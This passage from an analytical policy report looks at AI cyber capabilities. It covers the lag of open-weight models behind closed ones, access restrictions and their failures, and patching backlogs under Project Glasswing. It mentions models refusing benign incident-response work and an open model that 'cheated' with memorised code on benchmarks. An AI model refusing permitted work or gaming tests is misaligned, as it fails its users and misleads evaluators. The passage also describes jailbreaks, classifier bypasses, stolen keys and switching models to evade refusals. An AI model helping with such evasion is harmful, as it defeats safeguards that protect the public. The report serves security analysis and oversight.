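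The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most direct comparison for cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks called cyber ranges, which require a long series of steps. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and a closed model released almost seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI had previously found gaps of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

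AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because there were only a few. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimated open models, since it did little to draw out their best performance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the shorter figure, as it likewise rated the model's cyber ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Researchers have since tested stronger open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured GLM-5.3 with Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, matched Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Moonshot published the weights about five months after Anthropic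 launched Mythos 5. AISI concluded that open models had improved but the gap had broadly held.

| Estimate in 2026 | Open model | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Best open models since January | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
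| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General capability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated cyberattacks | About 5 months |

Open-weight models fall further behind closed models between open releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general capability when its weights were released on November 4. By December 3, no better open model had come out, and the lag had grown to 93 days. These figures count only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind a restricted model may be longer.

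A lag of this length leaves defenders little time. If the only substitute is an open model that arrives on a known date, and defenders again take six months on average, they would finish before it arrives 49% of the time with a four-month lag and 69% of the time with a seven-month lag.

Biology has no comparable series of estimates. OpenAI's gpt-oss tests are more than a year old, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Zhang notes that by February 2026, Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

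### How soon others matched Mythos

Another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in cyber ability within about three weeks. AISI counts both models' advances in this area among the largest it has seen. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of CAISI's capture-the-flag exercises, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits, scoring 57.2% on ExploitBench to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. Because GPT-5.5 was generally available, anyone who could get around its safeguards soon had a substitute for some of Mythos Preview's abilities.

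Aisle's test with the FreeBSD flaw suggested that open models could do some of the same work. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported in a headline that GLM-5.2 had "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding". But finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and GLM-5.2 scored just 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests.

The next open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, along with the patches that fix them, and awards credit for each stage of an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, mostly for early stages, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

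In August, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on the same benchmark, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because scores vary by a few points between test runs. In late September, Anthropic's own researchers accepted that the head start was over. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) states that models as capable as Mythos Preview at building exploits "have now arrived".

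GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic still expected other developers to need another 6 to 12 months. The company has an interest in stressing the danger of a rival without strong safeguards, but other testers also found a large advance. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

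### Benchmark scores and real attacks

Benchmarks usually leave out some of the work an attacker must do. ExploitBench supplies the flaw, and Aisle supplied the relevant piece of code, but a real attacker has to find the flaw and then carry out the attack. Cornelißen notes that in the original CyberGym paper, models produced 759 crashes, of which people confirmed only 9 as previously unknown flaws.

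The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) that the model performed in a similar range to Claude Opus 4.6 overall, with comparable technical depth on short tasks. GLM-5.2 often got through the first stages of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios but completed none of them. It also solved nothing in a test of open-ended research on real targets. Irregular concluded that the model mainly lacked the ability to keep a long attack going.

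*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models began the same progression about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By this measure, open-weight models' lag was longer than ExploitBench suggests.

Irregular also tested how well GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the company had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful attempts Irregular examined, memorised code contributed to the answer. In some cases this only confirmed what the model had already found, and closed models do the same. But a planted flaw is easier to spot when a model remembers the original code, so a good score may overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software.

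Reliability also matters. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. With a 10% success rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network failed attempts can alert the defenders, so an attacker may not get ten tries.

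*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test closer to a real attack. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, sometimes publishes the code of a security fix before users receive the update. In offline experiments, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. It built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took less than 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing, though setting up and running the Firefox experiments cost more than $100,000.

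Similar attempts on Chrome cost around $100,000 and failed. GLM-5.3 was therefore an adequate substitute for attacking one major browser but apparently not another, at least with the methods Ament and colleagues tried. They note that attempts with better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

Some criminals may not need a model as good as Mythos. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that a moderately capable model, run privately and unmonitored, could speed up many ordinary steps of criminals' work, and that most of the criminal economy is not held up by any one difficult task. If he is right, these criminals already had an adequate substitute for Mythos in June, two months before GLM-5.3 was released.

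### Who can use a published model first

Few people could run the largest open models themselves. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Renting a hosted copy costs far less. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models it used as a reference.

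Ament and colleagues described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise, and no provider blocked the work. Casual attackers can therefore use a large open model without buying hardware. In Commey's model, they are the group that gains most from release.

Defenders can rent the same models at the same prices, but they have more work left to do. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Commey tested how much this matters by adding a delay between publication and effective use for each group. With the other assumptions unchanged, immediate release with safeguards beat a defender-first window only when defenders put the model to effective use sooner than skilled attackers did.

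### What shortens the wait

Rival releases have done most to shorten the wait for an equivalent model. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each became the leading open model for cyber work, and their weights came out between mid-June and early November, about seven weeks apart on average. All four came from two Chinese companies, so the pace depends on a small number of decisions.

Distillation can speed up a rival's next release. It is much harder under partner-only release than under general release, because outsiders can't open an account to collect the model's answers.

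Some researchers suspect that GLM-5.2 is partly a copy of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Note's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a summary of an Axios story. They base this partly on how fast the model improved, which could have other explanations. If they are right, Z.ai copied models that any customer could use, so withholding Mythos Preview would not have prevented the copying.

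Commey's model adds together the rates of the separate routes to an equivalent AI model, so closing one route removes only that route's share of the total. Suppose distillation accounts for 0.40 of the skilled attackers' assumed rate of 0.95 a year. Blocking it completely would lengthen their average wait from 1.05 to 1.8 years. If distillation accounted for only 0.05, blocking it would lengthen the wait by less than a month.

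Unlike a public release, theft gives only the thief access to the model. Defenders who lack access wait as long as before, so λ<sub>S</sub> rises while λ<sub>D</sub> stays the same. This can't be seen in estimates of the gap between open and closed models, since a spy agency with stolen weights has no reason to publish them. An outsider who gets into a partner's account without stealing the weights can use the model only until someone notices.

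### Whether chip limits lengthen it

Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so governments may be able to delay equivalent models by limiting access to advanced chips. Commey points out that US chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. The US has also both tightened and loosened its controls. In January 2026, it began reviewing some exports to China of chips up to the class of NVIDIA's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

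Chinese developers could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19 targets this practice. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

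The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reports from unnamed sources that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If Moonshot were the only source of open models and each release started five months behind the closed frontier, the gap would grow to 11 months before the next release on a six-month schedule, and to 17 months on a twelve-month schedule. Defenders would gain six months at the widest point, and probably more, because a developer short of chips would also tend to start further behind.

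This forecast comes from a company that would benefit if the US government relaxed the rule, and it is conditional on a complete loss of access. The rule came too late to affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had already published.

Substitutes can also come from American developers such as Amazon, which published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1. Raschka found that Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the closed frontier in general capability, compared with 64 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. If Chinese developers fell more than six months behind, American open models could become the first substitutes, and limits on the chips that Chinese companies use would not delay their release.

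## Whether restrictions keep out the people they target

A delay of several months before rivals catch up helps defenders only if attackers cannot use the restricted model in the meantime. Developers try to keep attackers out by limiting access to chosen partners, checking who holds each account, blocking dangerous requests with classifiers, and securing the weights. Much of the detailed evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its safeguards work but has also published many of their failures.

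### Partner lists

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a list of partners, but a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on April 7, the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reached it through an outside vendor's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, and that the group gave Bloomberg a live demonstration.

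Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond the vendor's. But according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, the group still had the model when Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later, and had used it continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic had by then announced an investigation but had not explained how it would prevent a repeat. The account rules in its verification programme apply to customers, so by themselves they would not stop people who get in through a vendor.

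David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Even a small risk per person adds up across a group that large. If each person had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 26% with 300 people and 95% with 3,000.

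Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, since a random online group had managed it, but that is a guess. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports no malicious cyber activity on any Mythos or Fable model. Still, if a merely curious group could keep its access for two weeks, a more careful one might escape notice for longer.

A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but none worked. Anthropic also saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although Chinese companies were distilling its public models on a large scale. Partner-only access can therefore leak to a few people and still keep out those who need thousands of accounts.

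### Account and identity checks

Most people who misuse a hosted model do so through an account that looks legitimate. The table gives five cases from Anthropic's September report.

| Who used Claude | Whose accounts they used | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| A hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media | Customers' accounts, through stolen API keys | A month |
| An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters | A victim's account, through a stolen API key | About three weeks |
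| A lone producer of fake political news in Bangladesh | Their own | 29 accounts |
| Customers of an unauthorised resale service | The reseller's | More than a dozen customers within days |
| Operators linked to Alibaba, who were distilling Claude | False accounts | Nearly 5,000 accounts in one group |

An identity check does not stop the use of stolen keys, because the real owner has already passed it. The thief gets free computing power and something to sell, and any attack appears to come from the owner. Anthropic says thieves took these keys from customers and never compromised its own systems. Its rule that approved organisations replace their keys every seven days would have ended both thefts in the table much sooner. The rule helps less if the thief still controls the customer's computer, because some malware keeps collecting new credentials as the victim creates them.

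Bans often interrupt access only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned the 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the operators moved their traffic to a second group of accounts. Anthropic also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only some of its bans. Such counts are hard to interpret because one person may hold many accounts and nobody knows how many Anthropic missed.

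Most of these people only had to get past the ordinary checks for new customers. The stricter checks for trusted access would make opening thousands of false accounts much harder, but not impossible. The criminal group that sought the unreleased Claude model also collected verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and captured identity checks that its victims had completed.

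An identity check may not settle whether someone should have access, even if the applicant answers honestly. Checking the applicant's employer and project can reveal more. The users of the banned life-science platform included real virologists. One grant application concerned changes that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immunity, work that could help vaccine research or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists intended harm. It was concerned partly because the application gave the impression of civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

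Some rules also require information that a developer does not have. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended its models for everyone in June because it could not reliably verify in real time which users were foreign nationals covered by the US order.

### What tests of classifiers can show

Classifiers examine the request itself, so they can stop someone who has already passed the account checks. The most serious way to defeat them is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to help with a wide range of harmful requests. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one in a bug bounty and found none, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another tester tried single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences.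 Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

Finding nothing in 1,000 hours does not mean that a universal jailbreak takes at least 1,000 hours to find. If testers find them at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e<sup>−1000*r*</sup>.

This chance is still 5% when *r* is about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 334 hours. By the usual 5% threshold, the bug bounty results therefore do not rule out that finding a jailbreak takes an average of 334 hours, which ten people working full time would put in within a week. Real attackers may be more or less skilled than the testers, and Anthropic could ban the attackers' accounts or improve the classifiers while they worked.

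The classifiers divert under 5% of sessions to a weaker model. This figure mainly shows how often they affect customers. It includes harmless requests the classifiers stopped by mistake and leaves out harmful ones they missed.

UK AISI has got past the safeguards of every system it has tested. Computer Weekly reports that its testers used to find universal jailbreaks in minutes but later needed several hours. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance between models, so equally capable models may differ widely in how easily people can misuse them, and developers have to build resistance deliberately. AISI has also developed an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and as such tools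 improve, hours of human effort become a poorer measure of safety.

According to Anthropic, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. Researchers at Amazon had found a narrower bypass, which prompted the US order of June 12. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the bypass in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

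*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, using four families of automated attack. The attacks ran on HackAgent, a toolkit that directs one AI model to attack another and scores the replies (Franco, 2026). Three other models then voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted after each attempt. A developer that tests only against known tricks will therefore overestimate its protection.

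The results for Opus 4.8 also matter for Fable 5, because its diverted requests go to Opus 4.8. Someone who then bypasses the safeguards on Opus 4.8 gets harmful help, but only from the weaker model.

### Which bypasses matter

A count of jailbreaks says little without a measure of what each one unlocks. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block.
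- High-risk work, such as developing exploits, which they should block until the company can better tell who is asking.
- Low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find, which they allow in part.
- Benign work, such as debugging or analysing logs, which they should allow.

Fable 5's classifiers are deliberately broad, so a bypass may unlock only help that Anthropic would have liked to give anyway. Anthropic says the bypasses reported by the end of June were of this kind. It found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers.

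Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks takes account of such substitutes. Its criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw just before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

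Broad classifiers also burden defenders. Anthropic lists incident response as benign work, yet hosted models refused to do it for Hugging Face in July.

In biology, classifiers may let risky work through even when nobody tries to trick them. One customer of the resale service used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour on genes that help orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers used Claude to study venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic concludes that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that developers can offer the strongest biological abilities safely only through trusted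 access.

### Security of the weights

Less is publicly known about how well weights are protected, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft up to December 2025. The people who used Mythos Preview without permission did not need the weights because they got access to a hosted copy, which Anthropic could still switch off.

The absence of publicly reported breaches is weaker evidence that model weights are secure than that other access restrictions work. Someone using a stolen key has to send requests to the developer, which can check them for unusual activity. But a thief can run stolen weights privately, so a developer that misses the theft may never learn of it.

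### What 30 days of data can reveal

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss a project made up of ordinary requests. Anthropic describes a buyer who used Claude to obtain goods for Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. The buyer asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, none of which looked suspicious on its own.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule addresses this gap. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, stored data lets automated systems compare activity over time and across accounts. They might detect that someone has started using an accounting firm's key to probe foreign networks, or that several new accounts are working on parts of the same attack. The company can also search old traffic for a newly discovered jailbreak.

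People who evade Anthropic's controls have sought out services that keep no data. The life-science platform used one to hide what its customers were asking. Those customers could still reach Claude through similar services after the ban in May.

Retention mostly helps after misuse has begun. In one ShinyHunters attack, the intruders used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Finding a pattern of misuse days later is too late to help that victim, but it can help protect others.

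Many businesses objected to the rule, especially those with legal duties to protect sensitive information. Anthropic responded in September by announcing storage that customers control. Its software still searches a rolling window of the data, but sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. In August, OpenAI had announced a system that monitors use without keeping prompts or answers, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

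Anthropic's new arrangement should work well against stolen keys, since a customer such as a bank wants to know if a criminal is using its account. It offers less protection if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, because they may receive the warning. Separate storage may also make it harder to detect one attacker using keys stolen from two organisations.

### Moving between models and developers

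People blocked by one model's safeguards can switch to another model. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil Fable 5's cyber abilities but gave up on that model because its classifiers spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Z.ai's employees then continued the project with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they considered their safeguards weaker.

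The life-science platform automated this kind of switch. Its operator changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. A customer would not need to know which developer had refused.

Blocking a person from stronger models can reduce the help they get, even if they can still use weaker ones. Over several weeks, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a dangerous bird flu virus to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest. Anthropic judged that these models mainly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. A refusal therefore removes most of the benefit when the next model the person can reach is much weaker, but it only delays someone who can switch to an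 equally capable one.

A user can also divide a task among models from different developers so that no single developer sees all of it. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI characters posed as real people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them in two weeks, and at least 25,000 people took part in the conversations. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired, and a third model made profile pictures. The studio did not need to jailbreak Claude, because Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app and the fraud was not visible within any one conversation.

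Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they can't show how common such combinations are. Each developer sees only the requests that reach its own systems. Anthropic learned a good deal about the life-science platform's switching because the operator had used Claude to write much of the code for it. Anthropic passed what it knew about the platform and the dating apps to the other developers involved, which could then search their own records. But if a user runs part of a task with an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has a record of that part.

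## Whether chosen recipients turn early access into protection

Keeping a model from attackers gives defenders time, but they still have to use that time. The formula for a defender-first window treats their work as a single event, while Anthropic's published figures divide it into steps, from finding a flaw to patching it, and show that some steps take far longer than others.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

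Anthropic reported that the first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual in one release.

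Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners have repaired. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco patch their own software quietly, and that those fixes do not appear in Anthropic's public counts.

More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) tracks the vulnerabilities it finds on a public dashboard, from discovery to patch. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with those from May. Coopersmith (2026) shared some of the May figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The counts cover only Anthropic's models, so they do not measure OpenAI's programmes.

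| Step | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model found a possible flaw | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| People reviewed it | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Reviewers confirmed it | 1,587 (same group) | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | No figure | No figure |

Most findings are held up at human review or patching. By November, people had reviewed only 17% of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched only 12% of those reported to them. Reviewers confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, so false alarms do not explain the delay.

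Between May and November, the total number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the number of patches by about 23. The backlog of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it, even if no new reports arrived.

This estimate is probably too gloomy. Many reports were less than 90 days old in November, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others may decide a bug isn't worth fixing. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. But if that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

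VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen traces the difference to Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where only 217 entries have the status "fixed", while the total of 629 includes every finding for which a maintainer has released a patch. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to be critical, but its figures match the ledger.

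Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own. VulnCheck also takes the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but the definition doesn't support that reading. An earlier VulnCheck article gives better evidence for this worry. It notes that Aisle found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

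VulnCheck has linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. It concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also have exploited few flaws if maintainers had patched the important ones in time, so the low count doesn't show whether the programme worked.

The timing is less favourable to Glasswing. On August 28, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. More than two months later, 88% of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software still had no known patch. Anthropic keeps the details private at first, so attackers would have to find most of these flaws themselves, but they now had a capable model to search with.

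### The load on maintainers

Anthropic pays six outside firms to check the vulnerabilities it finds before it reports them, and says this human review is what limits its pace. In October it began offering OSS Scanner, which sends reports to open-source projects that sign up, without a person checking the reports first (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). By November, 63% of all the findings Anthropic had reported had gone to maintainers without independent review. This gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

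The experience of curl, a free tool for transferring data that has billions of installations, shows how much work this can be. The project joined OSS Scanner in late October and received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email on November 5. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
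| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic's reviewers confirm. Few of these problems mattered for security, though, so a high confirmation rate is a poor guide to how many findings need an urgent patch.

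Curl is also one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, and less-examined software may have worse flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. It would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have since patched it, and a single repair like that can protect users more than dozens of minor ones.

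Six people assess curl's security reports, an unpaid role (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*). They received about ten reports a day for several days in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. Assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick, according to slides from his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Even at four hours a report, ten reports a day would take 40 hours of work daily, or nearly seven hours from each of the six.

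People sometimes advise the team to ignore reports written with AI. Stenberg (2026) replies in *ignore the slop* that these reports are typically accurate, so ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws.

Since October 26, the curl team has instead handled reports of low and medium severity in public, hoping that more people will help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, but writes that the key maintainers are at "the brink of what we can muster". In early December the team postponed work on another 25 findings from Anthropic until after its next release, according to Stenberg's weekly email of December 5, 2026.

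Anthropic is only one source of this work. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have reported the same 45 findings if curl had not joined OSS Scanner, because many people now have capable AI tools. Restricting Mythos therefore did not spare maintainers the flood of reports. Some had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow its own.

In August, Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that the money comes as credits, and that grants will support patching, automation and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits for AI models help maintainers only with work that a model can do. Some of the patches Anthropic suggested to curl were almost exactly right, but most fixes still took human effort. After serious flaws in the programming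 language PHP became known, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for sustained investment in open-source security.

Flaws get fixed faster where there are staff to fix them. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product for businesses, customers had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. The customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general release. Anthropic says the difference arose because these businesses were fixing their own code. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a project at the software company Red Hat has dealt with 400 open-source flaws. These totals may include many minor flaws, but they suggest that for much of the work, having people to make repairs matters more than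 having the strongest model.

Checking findings carefully before reporting them also helps. Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project that has reported 120 findings to 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His team checks every finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. This limits how many flaws the team can report, so the method alone would not clear a list of 38,000.

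### Installing patches and the November outages

A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's dashboard does not count installations, and many users run old versions of software for years. For its December release, the curl team was adapting 43 patches for three older versions it still supports. Meanwhile, a published patch can help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

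In May, Anthropic advised organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them. In November, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*), and some of them blamed hurried patching. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. Banks reportedly gave a similar explanation for theirs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*).

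Patching does not explain all the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its own, and the Trump administration saw no sign that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase were launch partners in Glasswing, but that does not show that a Glasswing finding led to any of their outages.

Installing more patches raises the chance of an outage, even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose each patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. An organisation that installs 20 patches a month then has about a 10% chance of at least one outage that month. If it installs 100, the chance is about 39%. Less testing would also make each patch riskier, which is what worries the former security officials cited in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

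Waiting is risky too, because it gives attackers longer to work from the published patch. Organisations can reduce the pressure to patch quickly with protections that do not depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings and multi-factor login, which Anthropic also recommends. They can also install fixes for the most serious flaws first and test the rest for longer, but this requires reliable severity ratings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely.

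### Defenders who had to wait

In June, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Glasswing. It thought hundreds of thousands of defenders would need such tools. If the number were 200,000, the expanded programme would reach about one in a thousand.

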